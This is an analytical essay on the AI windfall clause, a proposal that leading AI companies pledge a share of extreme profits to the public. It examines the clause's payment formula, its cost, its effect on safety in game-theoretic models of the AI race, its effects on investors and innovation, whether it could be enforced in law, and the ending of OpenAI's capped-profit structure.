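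### Keeping a reason to earn more

Each rate applies only within its band, so a company has no reason to keep its profit just below a threshold. Before tax, a signatory keeps 99 cents of an extra dollar in the 1% band, 80 cents in the 20% band and 50 cents in the top band. If the clause instead took 20% of a company's entire profit from the 1% mark, a company just below the mark would need to raise its profit by about a quarter before it was better off.

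O'Keefe and colleagues leave ordinary taxes out of the formula because of the legal and economic complexity, though they think a final version might have to include them. If A pays corporate tax at 21% and can deduct its windfall payment from its taxable profit, it keeps about 63 cents of an extra dollar in the 20% band and 40 cents in the top band. If it can't deduct the payment, it keeps 59 cents and 29 cents. American law limits a company's deduction for charitable gifts to 10% of its taxable income. A's payment is slightly above that limit, so it could deduct most but not all of it.

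O'Keefe and colleagues also expect a signatory to spend some time in the 1% band before it reaches the 20% band, which would let it get used to paying. How long depends on how fast its profit grows, since crossing the whole band requires tenfold growth relative to the world economy. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times what it had been a year earlier. That growth started from only $1.2 billion, and a company that already earns $126 billion will find it much harder to grow at that pace. But if transformative AI made such growth possible, the period of small payments could end in a year or two.

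### One winner or five

The formula's main weakness is that it applies to each company separately. Suppose the AI industry earns 4.5% of gross world product, or about $5.7 trillion in 2026. The table shows what the distributor receives if one company earns all of it, and if five companies each earn 0.9% of gross world product.

| | One company | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each | 4.5% of gross world product | 0.9% |
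| Payment by each | 0.709% | 0.008% |
| Payment as a share of profit | about 16% | under 1% |
| Total payment in 2026 dollars | $895 billion | $51 billion |

The industry earns the same amount in both cases, but the single company pays almost 18 times as much as the five companies combined. A worker who lost a job to AI would have lost just as much in either case.

One defence is that five rivals would compete on price, so their profits would be smaller and their customers would already have received part of the gain. This is a good answer if the companies compete. But each could instead have a monopoly in a different industry, such as medicine, law, finance, logistics or software, and charge monopoly prices while still owing almost nothing.

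The formula also gives a large company a reason to split up. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of subsidiaries, so A couldn't avoid paying by moving money within its own group. But if a company that earned 4.5% split into five independent companies and gave its shareholders stock in all of them, the shareholders would own the same businesses as before and save more than $840 billion a year. To prevent this, the contract would have to bind any companies that A later created in this way and require their profits to be counted together.

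A lower threshold would reduce the problem. If the 20% rate began at 0.1% of gross world product, the five companies would together owe 0.8% of gross world product and the single company 0.88%, which is close to equal treatment. But far fewer companies would sign, because they would owe large sums at profit levels they might actually reach.

Another fix would be to add up the profits of all signatories, apply the formula to the total, and divide the bill in proportion to profit. The five companies would then pay about 16% of their profits, just as the single company would. But each company's bill would depend partly on its rivals' profits, and the companies would have to agree on the arrangement together. Hua and Belfield advised companies to sign separately to avoid that kind of agreement.

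### What companies would owe in 2026

O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company that would have owed anything in 2018, the state oil company Saudi Aramco. It made about $111 billion in profit, when 0.1% of gross world product was $86 billion, so on that figure it would have owed roughly $250 million. The actual amount would have been higher, because the $111 billion is profit after tax and the clause counts profit before tax.

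At its late 2026 pace of $310 billion in profit a year, Nvidia would owe 1% of the $184 billion above the threshold, which is $1.8 billion, or 0.6% of its profit. A company such as Alphabet would owe nothing on its first $126 billion of profit and $100 million on each further $10 billion.

Anthropic, one of the companies that develop the most advanced models, would have owed nothing. It made an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026. Even if all of that revenue had been profit, four such quarters would have totaled $68 billion, about half of what a company must earn before it owes anything.

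Anthropic's accounts also show how hard it can be to say what a company's profit is. For the first half of 2026, Nolan gives a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million, and an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion. The adjusted figure excludes share-based pay and non-cash gifts to charity. Most of the net loss is a $72.4 billion accounting charge, which Anthropic had to record because notes that investors can convert into its shares had risen in value.

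Profit before tax normally includes the charge a company records when its convertible notes rise in value. This would be awkward for a windfall clause, because the notes rise when investors expect the company to do well, so the charge would reduce what the company owed just as its prospects improved. The problem ends once investors have converted their notes, but a contract should still name the exact line in the accounts on which the contribution is based.

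A company can also keep its profit low by spending more. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that signatories might buy equipment they don't need, but useful spending has the same effect. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion of its $11.6 billion revenue on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Part of that money becomes profit for cloud companies and chip makers. A windfall from AI could therefore be spread among companies along the supply chain, some of which never signed the clause, with each company's profit below the 1% mark.

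### What it would cost to sign

The company will probably never owe $488 billion a year, and any payment is far in the future. O'Keefe and colleagues rely partly on this when they argue that directors may lawfully sign the clause.

To estimate the cost, they imagine a company that in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it succeeds, it owes $488.12 billion every year forever. They reduce future payments by 10% for each year of waiting, since that is roughly the return investors expect from internet software companies. With t as the number of years after 2019, the expected cost is:

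1% × sum of ($488.12 billion × 0.9^t), for t = 41, 42, 43 and so on = $649 million

After 41 years, 0.9^t is about 0.0133, so the payment in 2060 counts as $6.5 billion. All the payments together count as ten times that, or $64.9 billion, and 1% of this is $649 million.

Multiplying by 0.9 is not the usual way to discount at 10%. A company that can earn 10% needs to set aside 90.9 cents now to have a dollar next year, so the usual method divides by 1.1 for each year:

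1% × sum of ($488.12 billion / 1.1^t), for t = 41, 42, 43 and so on = $1.08 billion

The difference between 90 cents and 90.9 cents is small in any one year, but over more than four decades it raises the estimate by two-thirds.

The cost also depends on how inflation is treated and how long the company survives. The payments are in 2010 dollars and exclude inflation, while the returns that investors expect usually include it. Using a discount rate of 8% instead of 10% to allow for this raises the cost from $1.08 billion to about $2.8 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite research by Daepp and others which found that half of listed companies disappear within about a decade. If winning AI companies disappeared at the same rate, the cost at 10% would fall to about $650 million, close to the original estimate.

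O'Keefe and colleagues compare their figure with the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, which gave about $414 million in 2010 dollars. They conclude that the clause would cost only about 60% more. With the usual discounting, it would cost 2.6 times as much. But the comparison overstates the clause's relative cost, because Gilead's figure covers one year and the clause's covers all future years. At a 10% rate, $1.08 billion is equivalent to about $108 million a year, roughly a quarter of what Gilead gave.

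The estimate depends much more on how likely the windfall is and how soon it would come. If the chance is 10% instead of 1%, the cost is ten times as high, at $10.8 billion. The next table also varies the date of the first payment, while keeping the payments at $488 billion a year.

| First payment | 1% chance of a windfall | 10% chance of a windfall |
|---|---|---|
| In 41 years | $1.08 billion | $10.8 billion |
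| In 20 years | $8 billion | $80 billion |
| In 10 years | $21 billion | $207 billion |

A windfall ten years away would probably mean smaller payments, because the world economy would be smaller than in 2060. With A's $264 billion a year, the last figure would be $112 billion. That is still about a hundred times the cost calculated for a 1% chance of a windfall in 41 years, so a leading AI company in late 2026 can learn very little from a 2020 estimate about what it would be giving up.

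The cost looks more stable as a share of the profits the company expects. In the 2060 example, the company gives up just under 10% of the windfall, however likely the windfall is. When its chance of success rises from 1% to 10%, the cost of the promise and the value of the expected profits both rise tenfold. If a company refuses to sign because the cost has grown, its prospects have usually improved too.

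O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company more likely to earn windfall profits might promise less, so that signing has about the same expected cost for every company. A company with a 10% chance of a windfall would then pay about $49 billion a year if it won, while one with a 1% chance would pay $488 billion. This would make it easier to sign up the leading companies. But the most likely winners would owe the least, and the distributor would receive a large payment only if a company with a small chance won.

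### Other ways to measure what a company owes

O'Keefe and colleagues also describe several alternatives to charging a share of profit. To compare them, suppose that A earns 2% of gross world product and is worth $40 trillion, while another company, D, makes no profit but is worth $2 trillion. The table shows what each would owe in one year under terms invented for this example.

| Basis | Terms | A owes | D owes |
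|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | The 2020 formula | $264 billion | Nothing |
| Market value | 1% of any value above 1% of gross world product | $387 billion | $7 billion |
| Shares | The distributor owns 10%, and all profit goes out as dividends | $253 billion | Nothing |
| Cap on returns | Investors put in $200 billion and may receive 100 times that | Nothing for about eight years, then all its profit | Nothing |

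O'Keefe and colleagues think market value is an especially promising basis for the contribution, because managers can't easily push it down without upsetting shareholders. But a company might have to pay in a year when it made no profit. For example, before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, Tully reported an anticipated value of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion, although the company was making an operating loss. Such a company could pay in new shares instead of cash.

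Market value also reflects the profits investors expect in later years, so payments would begin well before a windfall. This would bring in money while workers were only starting to lose their jobs. But if the expected profits never came, shareholders would have given away part of a gain they never received.

A company could instead promise shares. If it has 900 million shares and creates another 100 million for the distributor once its profit passes the threshold, the distributor owns 10% of the company and receives 10% of every dividend. A contingent convertible bond can do this automatically. The distributor holds the bond from the beginning, and the bond turns into shares only if profit passes the threshold.

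Giving the distributor shares would make it easier for a signatory to raise money. Investors might avoid a company that has promised away part of its future profits, but the company could offer them preferred shares, which would have a claim on the windfall ahead of the distributor's. But each new issue of preferred shares could leave less for the distributor. The distributor would also have to wait for the directors to pay a dividend, or else sell its shares.

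O'Keefe and colleagues recommend that these shares carry no votes. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors who hand over control of a company generally have to seek the best price for it. Giving away a controlling stake could break that rule. Non-voting shares avoid this problem, but they give the public no more say over A's systems than cash would.

The remaining option is to cap what investors can receive at a multiple of what they put in, as OpenAI did in 2019, and give the rest to the distributor. The cap targets those who would gain most, the early investors who happened to back the winner. A tax-like charge on the whole company would fall equally on a pension fund that had just bought its shares at a high price.

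A cap on investors' returns takes no account of the size of the world economy, and a company that has raised a lot of money can pay its investors a lot before reaching the cap. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. If those investors could receive up to 100 times their money, they could take $6.5 trillion before the distributor received anything from their shares. A cap of five times would lower that threshold to $325 billion, but an investor who thought the company had a 10% chance of success would refuse to invest, because success would have to return ten times the investment just to break even on average.

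Caps also become awkward when shares change hands. If an early investor paid $1 for a share with a cap of $100 and has already received $60 in dividends, anyone who buys that share can receive at most another $40, however much the company earns. A newer share in the same company might still have its full allowance left. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a company could end up with a class of shareholders who can never receive another dividend. Those shareholders would have no financial reason to care whether the company stayed profitable, even though the distributor's income would now depend on its profits.

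## How a promise to share changes the race

A windfall clause governs what happens to the prize after A, B and C have raced under rules of fair competition. But the companies would know its terms while they were still racing, so the size of the payment, and even the choice of recipients, can affect how they compete. If the winner keeps less, a company has less to lose by not winning and may be more willing to spend time on safety. It may also attract fewer investors or do less research.

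### Why caution is expensive in a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. It has three main ingredients:

- Capability, c, is how fast a team could go if it took no precautions. It is a random number between 0 and some maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.
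- Safety, s, is the chance that the team's AI works without a disaster. It runs from 0 to 1, and each team chooses its own.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival winning. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest capability minus caution (c − s) finishes first, so caution slows a team down. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

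Suppose A has a capability of 1.2, B has 1.0, enmity is 0.5, and both know all this. If A chose a safety level of 0.6, its score would be 0.6. B could just beat that by cutting its own safety to 0.4, which would be worth 0.4 to B. Letting A win would be worth only half of 0.6, or 0.3, so B would overtake. A therefore has to cut its safety until B has nothing to gain. This happens at 0.4, where B would have to go down to 0.2 to win, and letting A win is also worth 0.2. In general, with Δ for the gap in capability between the top two teams:

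winner's safety = Δ / e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

Here that is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. A larger lead or less enmity would make the race safer.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 2, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
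|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% |

A team that doesn't know where it or its rivals stand can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win it the race. If the leader knows every team's position, it cuts safety as far as it must to stay ahead of its closest rival, which is usually closer behind when there are five teams than when there are fewer.

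### What the promise adds

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to this model, under which the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Donation enmity, d, measures how much the firms dislike the causes that receive the money, from 0, where a donation is as good as winning, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

The clause makes the prize worth less to the winner, 1 − τd instead of 1. It also reduces the gap between winning and losing, because the donated part goes to the same causes whoever wins. The firms then behave as if their enmity were lower:

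effective enmity = e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

If A and B each pledge half the prize to causes with a donation enmity of 0.2, the prize is worth 0.9 to the winner. Effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.28. A can now choose a safety level of 0.2 / 0.28, or 0.72, and still win.

B's choice confirms this. To overtake A, B would have to cut its safety to 0.52, so overtaking would be worth 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.468 to B. If A wins instead, B values the half that A keeps at 0.5 and the half that A donates at 0.8, an average of 0.65. A's safety is 0.72, so letting A win is also worth 0.65 × 0.72 = 0.468, and B gains nothing by overtaking. The table shows the same calculation for other pledges.

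| Share pledged | Chance of disaster | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 56% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Everything | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both firms gain from quite drastic pledges, because the prize probably won't survive without them, and the better odds are worth more to each firm than the share it gives up. But a pledge of 10%, roughly what A would owe under the 2020 formula, hardly changes the risk.

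### Why firms might sign, and which might want to leave

The first of Bova and colleagues' three main findings is that firms benefit from joining a windfall clause in a wide range of cases. Suppose two firms must decide before they know their capabilities, with enmity at 0.5 and μ at 2. Without a clause, each has an expected payoff of about 0.58. If both pledge everything, the race becomes completely safe and each expects 1 − d, where d is donation enmity, so both gain as long as d is below 0.42.

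Bova and colleagues also found that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. With five firms, each can expect only 0.33 without a clause, so pledging everything is worthwhile up to a donation enmity of 0.67. The firms would sign even if they disliked the causes more than they disliked a rival's victory. The researchers sensibly add that nobody should make the race more dangerous to get signatures.

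Their third finding is that firms rarely want to withdraw once they learn each other's capabilities. At that stage, at least one possible clause benefits every firm if donation enmity is no more than 1 / (1 + s), where s is the leader's safety without a clause. In the example of A and B, s is 0.4, so the limit is about 0.71.

This third finding is weaker than it sounds. If the leader is so far ahead that it would choose complete safety anyway, the clause costs it money and gives it nothing in return, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. In their model, with the values above, the leader is that far ahead in 56% of races between two firms and 24% of races among five. Safety wouldn't suffer if such a leader withdrew, but the public would lose its share of a great fortune won safely.

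### What the results depend on

In the model, the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed. This stops a firm from benefiting from a safer race while leaving the promise to others, but it also lets any single firm block the clause by refusing to sign.

Bova and colleagues also assume that no firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster. A company might, however, earn one from chips or harmless software. It would still owe money under the clause, but with no danger to reduce, it would not get the benefit that made signing worthwhile.

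In the race model, safety also always slows firms down, and they compete for a single prize. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a more ordinary market. Firms that build products on an AI model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so its developer can charge them more for a safer one. Competition among those firms generally leads to more investment in safety. This may describe customer-service software better than a race to transformative AI, but it means competition doesn't always discourage caution.

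Finally, the model treats capability as fixed, so firms choose only how careful to be. They can't respond to a smaller prize by hiring fewer researchers or raising less money. This is partly why pledging the whole prize looks attractive in the model.

### Who receives the money

In the model, winners and losers feel the same about the donations. Larks (2023) argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, that real winners and losers may not. If managers choose the causes, the winning chief executive gains control of a vast fund for political and charitable projects, and a rival with opposite politics may dread that more than an ordinary business defeat. In the model's terms, the winner might have a donation enmity of 0 while the loser minds the donations as much as the winner's profits. The clause would then leave the gap between them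 as wide as before.

A windfall clause could even widen the gap between winning and losing the race. A hired chief executive normally receives only a small part of the profits. The rest goes to a broad group of shareholders, which may include rival executives through their pensions and other investments. If the clause moves money from shareholders to a fund that the winning company's managers control, those managers gain influence and their rivals lose dividends.

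O'Keefe and colleagues sketched distribution schemes outside the company's control, which would avoid this. When a commenter raised this point, Larks replied that companies making similar pledges had not, as far as Larks knew, set up binding trusts. Larks proposes that all firms name the same recipients in advance. This seems right, and the calculation by Bova and colleagues also requires it.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and treats the windfall clause as a payment to the rival. Two competitors decide when to deploy an AI worth V. Deployment costs I. The AI is safe with probability p, and otherwise each competitor suffers a loss of D, whichever of them deployed it. The runner-up receives a share S of the value. Going first is better than coming second if:

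(1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I > SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same on both sides and cancels out, so a bigger disaster doesn't deter the competitors. They deploy as soon as V reaches I / ((1 − 2S)p).

Suppose deployment costs $1 trillion, a disaster would cost each competitor $10 trillion, and the AI is 80% likely to be safe. Without sharing, they deploy once the AI is worth $1.25 trillion. Yet the first to deploy should expect a loss until V reaches $3.75 trillion, and the two together until it reaches $6.25 trillion. Tan's formula for the share that makes them wait until that point is:

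S = (1 − p)D / (I + 2(1 − p)D)

In this case S is 40%, and it never has to exceed half, however terrible the disaster.

But under the clause that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, the winner would pay the public, not the runner-up. If the same 40% went to charity, the competitors would deploy at about $2.1 trillion, well before $6.25 trillion, because each dollar the winner gives to charity narrows the gap between first and second place by one dollar, while each dollar given to the rival narrows it by two.

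Safety and fairness therefore favour different recipients. Paying B's shareholders would do most to reduce the pressure to race, but they gambled and lost, and have a much weaker claim to A's profits than the displaced workers do. Rivals that agreed to share profits with each other would also face harder questions under competition law than rivals that each promised money to a charity.

Sharing does little to weaken another motive that Tan describes. A developer that thinks its AI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, worth D times the difference between the two AIs' chances of being safe. In the example, if A believes its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and B's only 70%, this is worth $1 trillion, which cancels the cost of deployment. A would then want to go first even if the two had agreed to split the gains equally.

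Some other proposals would not divide the prize. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes that laboratories exchange data and compatible discoveries, which would make each laboratory more valuable. The laboratories would still have to negotiate and verify each deal.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries in which a country that loses safely receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W corresponds to enmity in the older model, so a treaty to share the gains would lower W.

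Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how the size of the prize affects speed. Three laboratories decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated risk of catastrophe by at least this much:

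Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan sets the number of laboratories, N, at 3; the monthly rate at which they discount the future, r, at 0.25%; the amount a month's lead improves the odds of winning, κ, at 0.075; and the prize's share of the industry's final value, π, at 0.5. These values give 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. When the prize's share falls to 0.25, the total falls to 4.5%, and laboratories accept delays they would otherwise refuse. They cut research from 50% of their computing power to about 8%, the race takes 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 48.7%.

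This is the best recent evidence that a smaller prize could make the race safer, but the cut would have to be very large. In Gan's baseline, the prize is three times what each laboratory keeps whether it wins or loses. Halving the prize's share of the total would mean taking away two-thirds of the prize. Taking 10% would lower the 8.3% only to about 7.9%.

The figures are also illustrative. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the laboratories would race at an assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, competition for the prize explains less of the danger.

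A rule that directly limited every laboratory's research would do much more, reducing the chance of catastrophe to about 6%. If only one laboratory slowed to the same pace, the chance would still be 57%. Rules that cover only safety would leave the motive to hurry in place. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up.

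Firms can hold back even without sharing the gains. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. When they are level, both pause unless their AI is too far beyond what safety research can handle, in which case they race. Greater danger makes them more likely to pause, the opposite of Tan's result. In Tan's model, a firm that waits only lets its rival impose the same risk, whereas here both can hold back. A promise to share therefore matters most when each company expects its rivals to keep racing whatever it does.

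### Investors who prefer a company that has not signed

If company A signs a windfall clause and company B does not, investors may prefer B because they could keep more of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern, and an especially serious one because it would make the more public-spirited company less likely to win the race.

How much a pledge deters investors depends on its size. If A has promised 10% of a windfall, it must be about 11% more likely than B to win to offer investors the same expected return. If A has promised 65%, the share that made the race between A and B completely safe, it must be almost three times as likely to win. A pledge small enough for investors to ignore would do little for safety unless every competitor made the same one.

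O'Keefe and colleagues' main reply is that a signatory could sell new investors preferred shares, which rank ahead of the distributor's claim. But investors protected in this way would have as much reason as before to want A to win quickly. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the problem needs careful economic analysis, and that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid creating perverse incentives.

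The condition that everyone must sign would solve the problem among existing competitors, but investors could still back a new or foreign company that appeared after the others had signed. A tax would cover newcomers in the same country, but not foreign rivals.

### Less reason to innovate

A company that keeps less of its profits also has less reason to make discoveries. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the clause affects only very unlikely profits, which make up little of a company's present value. This was more convincing in 2020 than it was by late 2026, when investors in a loss-making company such as Anthropic were paying mainly for large future profits.

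They also point out that the highest rate is 50%, which leaves a company something to gain from further investment, though perhaps not enough. Suppose A is in the 20% band and considers a data centre that would earn 15% a year before tax. After corporate tax at 21%, the return is 11.9%. If A also owes 20% under the clause and can't deduct the payment, the return is 8.9%. Investors who want 10% would then reject a project they would have approved without the clause.

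The effect is milder for spending that A can deduct from its profit immediately. If A spends $10 billion on research while it is in the 20% band, it owes $2 billion less that year, so the distributor in effect pays a fifth of the cost. But a company still in the race would pay the whole cost of its research and later give up part of the gain.

They also reply that a company will sign only if doing so is largely in its interest. But a company can sign while the promise is cheap and lose part of its reason to innovate later, when the promise is expensive. Its managers might also sign for the praise, or because a public campaign left them little choice.

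O'Keefe and colleagues add that more innovation is not always better, since companies don't bear all the harm their inventions cause. This is their strongest reply where the innovation is dangerous. But the clause takes a share of profits whether or not the invention causes harm, so it discourages a new medicine as much as a reckless experiment. They also suggest that once the gains are enormous, sharing them matters more than adding to them. Even in a very rich world, that doesn't follow if the next discovery would cure a common disease.

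Supporters of the clause can't claim that it would calm the race without affecting innovation. A promise that costs companies enough to make them more careful will probably also end some useful work. Under the 2020 formula, both effects look small for a company with A's profits. O'Keefe and colleagues designed that formula mainly to share wealth, and the case for it has to rest mainly on the money it would raise.

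## Whether companies can be held to their promises

A windfall clause raises money only if the company pays, perhaps decades after signing. Suppose A signed in 2026 and eventually owes $264 billion a year. Its shareholders would gain if a court found the promise void, or if A could move its profits somewhere the clause does not cover. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a binding contract to guard against this. OpenAI has since abandoned a well-known limit on its investors' returns, and Anthropic has made several new pledges, so there is now some evidence of how well such promises hold up.

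### Whether directors may promise so much

Directors must act in their company's best interests, so a shareholder might sue to stop them from giving its money away. But Delaware law allows companies to make charitable gifts. Under its business judgment rule, judges don't second-guess directors who acted in good faith, took reasonable care and had no personal stake in the decision. As O'Keefe and colleagues explain, a gift can pass this test even if its benefit to the company, such as goodwill, is uncertain or hard to measure.

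Delaware courts also expect gifts to be reasonable in size, and they use the federal limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. The only Delaware case O'Keefe and colleagues found on this is *Sullivan v. Hammer*. Occidental Petroleum had agreed to pay for a museum to house the art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer, and shareholders sued. One side valued the gift at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The court called the gift "within the range of reasonableness" without deciding which figure was right, and approved a settlement that let the museum go ahead. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the approval.

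The case offers limited support, because a judge who approves a settlement decides whether the compromise is fair, not who would have won at trial. But it suggests that even a payment under the windfall clause might look reasonable. Company A would owe about 10% of its profit, and a company with five times as much profit would owe 18%, slightly more than the highest estimate in *Sullivan*.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue, without relying on these percentages, that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day the directors agreed to it. They compare the clause to stock options. In 2005, when investors had recently valued Facebook at $100 million, the company gave Mark Zuckerberg options to buy its shares. By 2013 the options had brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but the options were probably appropriate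 in 2005 because nobody knew what they would become worth.

By the same reasoning, the clause becomes harder to defend as a windfall approaches. If Facebook had granted those options in early 2012, shortly before it listed at about $100 billion, its directors could not have called them cheap. The expected cost of a windfall clause rises from about $1 billion for a distant and unlikely windfall to more than $100 billion for a company with a 10% chance of one within ten years. That company's directors would have to believe it gained at least as much in return.

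A windfall clause might let a company pay lower wages. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% less than firms with a poor one. A company with a wage bill of $10 billion that could save that much would gain $3.8 billion a year, worth about $38 billion today at a 10% discount rate. This estimate is generous, since a windfall clause would hardly turn a poor reputation into a strong one, yet it covers only about a third of the cost. The rest would have to come from goodwill and a lower risk of heavy taxes or expropriation.

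The 10% guide is also hard to apply to a company like Anthropic, which made an operating loss in 2025. If a company has no taxable income, any gift exceeds 10% of it.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's business has had the same legal form since 2025. Directors of both companies can therefore defend a large gift even if it doesn't pay for itself. Directors of Nvidia or Alphabet, ordinary corporations that are much closer to owing money under the 2020 formula, still need the argument about expected cost.

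O'Keefe and colleagues argue that timing also helps directors because shareholders would find it procedurally difficult to challenge a clause long after the company signed it. A shareholder who objected only once the clause became expensive might be too late.

O'Keefe and colleagues also looked at China, though they stress that none of them is an expert on Chinese law. Under Chinese company law, companies should "bear social responsibilities". Courts don't enforce this provision, but it gives directors less reason to fear that generosity is unlawful.

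### Turning a gift into a debt

Even if A's directors had the power to make the promise, a court might not enforce it. American courts usually enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, which lawyers call consideration. A promise to make a gift often lacks consideration, so whoever made it can back out.

Under an exception called promissory estoppel, a court may enforce a promise made without consideration if the person making it should have expected someone to rely on it, someone did, and breaking it would be unjust. If the distributor hired staff and guaranteed an income to a million displaced workers because A had signed, A could not easily claim later that it had only been expressing a hope.

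Charities sometimes get even more protection. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, treats a charitable pledge as binding even if the charity can't show that it relied on it. Some state courts have followed this rule and others have refused, so whether a charity can enforce a pledge may depend on which state's law applies.

A famous New York case concerned a much smaller gift. Mary Yates Johnston promised Allegheny College $5,000, to be paid after her death. She paid $1,000 early and then withdrew the promise. When she died, the college sued her estate for the rest and won in 1927. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that by accepting the $1,000, the college had taken on a duty to name a fund after her, which counted as giving something in return. The small early payments in the 2020 formula could help a distributor in a similar way, and it could make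 its position safer by promising something specific in the contract itself.

Even if the contract is binding, a court can't make A pay money that the distributor has agreed to give up. If A's managers appoint the people who run the distributor, those people might release A from the promise just when it starts to matter. The distributor therefore has to be independent of A as well as legally entitled to the money.

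### Ways around a valid contract

O'Keefe and colleagues consider several ways in which a signatory might keep its promise on paper and avoid paying.

Even if the clause counts subsidiaries' profits, a signatory might book its profits in a parent or sister company that has not signed, so the contract should bind the parent too. Keeping earnings overseas, as American companies used to do to delay tax, wouldn't help a signatory avoid the clause, because the clause can count profits wherever the group earns them.

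A signatory might also pay its profits out to shareholders before the distributor could collect. But a Delaware company may pay dividends only out of its surplus, which is what remains after its debts. A legally binding windfall payment counts as a debt, so paying the shareholders first would be illegal, but if the promise was not binding, the shareholders could take everything.

The third possibility is to sell the AI to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues think this would be a bad deal for the shareholders. Suppose a system is worth $3 trillion and the clause takes two-thirds of whatever it earns, leaving $1 trillion for the shareholders. The clause would also take two-thirds of the sale price, which counts as profit, so the shareholders would lose money unless the buyer paid at least $3 trillion.

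A company could avoid a windfall clause by selling a promising system before it earns a windfall, unless the clause takes as much from the sale as it would have taken from the profits. Under the 2020 formula, a company owes nothing on its first $126 billion of profit in a year. Suppose a company, C, has no other profit and owns a system that a buyer not bound by the clause values at $120 billion, nearly all of it because the system might one day earn a windfall. If C keeps the system, the clause will take about a tenth of any windfall, so the system is worth about $108 billion to C's shareholders. At any price between $108 billion and $120 billion, both sides gain from the sale, C owes nothing, and the public loses its claim. To prevent this, the contract would have to require any buyer of the system to take on the clause.

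A contract also cannot stop people from leaving to start a company that it doesn't bind. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and a windfall clause that OpenAI had signed would not have bound Anthropic.

A very rich company could also try to outlast the distributor in court, since the distributor might have little money of its own until it won. Unless the court charged interest at the same rate, A could delay a single payment of $264 billion by a year, earn 10% on the money, and make $26 billion, more than enough to pay its lawyers. The company could also lobby for a law that cancelled the debt, or move to a country whose courts would not enforce it.

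The small payments due before a windfall could fund some of this litigation. A company whose profit is just under 1% of gross world product would already owe about $11 billion a year. Giving an independent trustee shares in advance would be safer still. The trustee would then own part of the company and would not need to sue for a payment each year, though it might still have to sue if the directors tried to dilute its shares or divert profits.

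### How OpenAI's cap ended

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a company under the nonprofit's control to raise money from investors, and it capped what they could earn. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would replace the cap with ordinary shares. He said the cap had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate advanced AI, but not when there were many good ones. This explanation is not very convincing, because if competition holds profits down, few investors will ever reach a cap of 100 times their money. Removing the cap matters to investors only if they think they might reach it.

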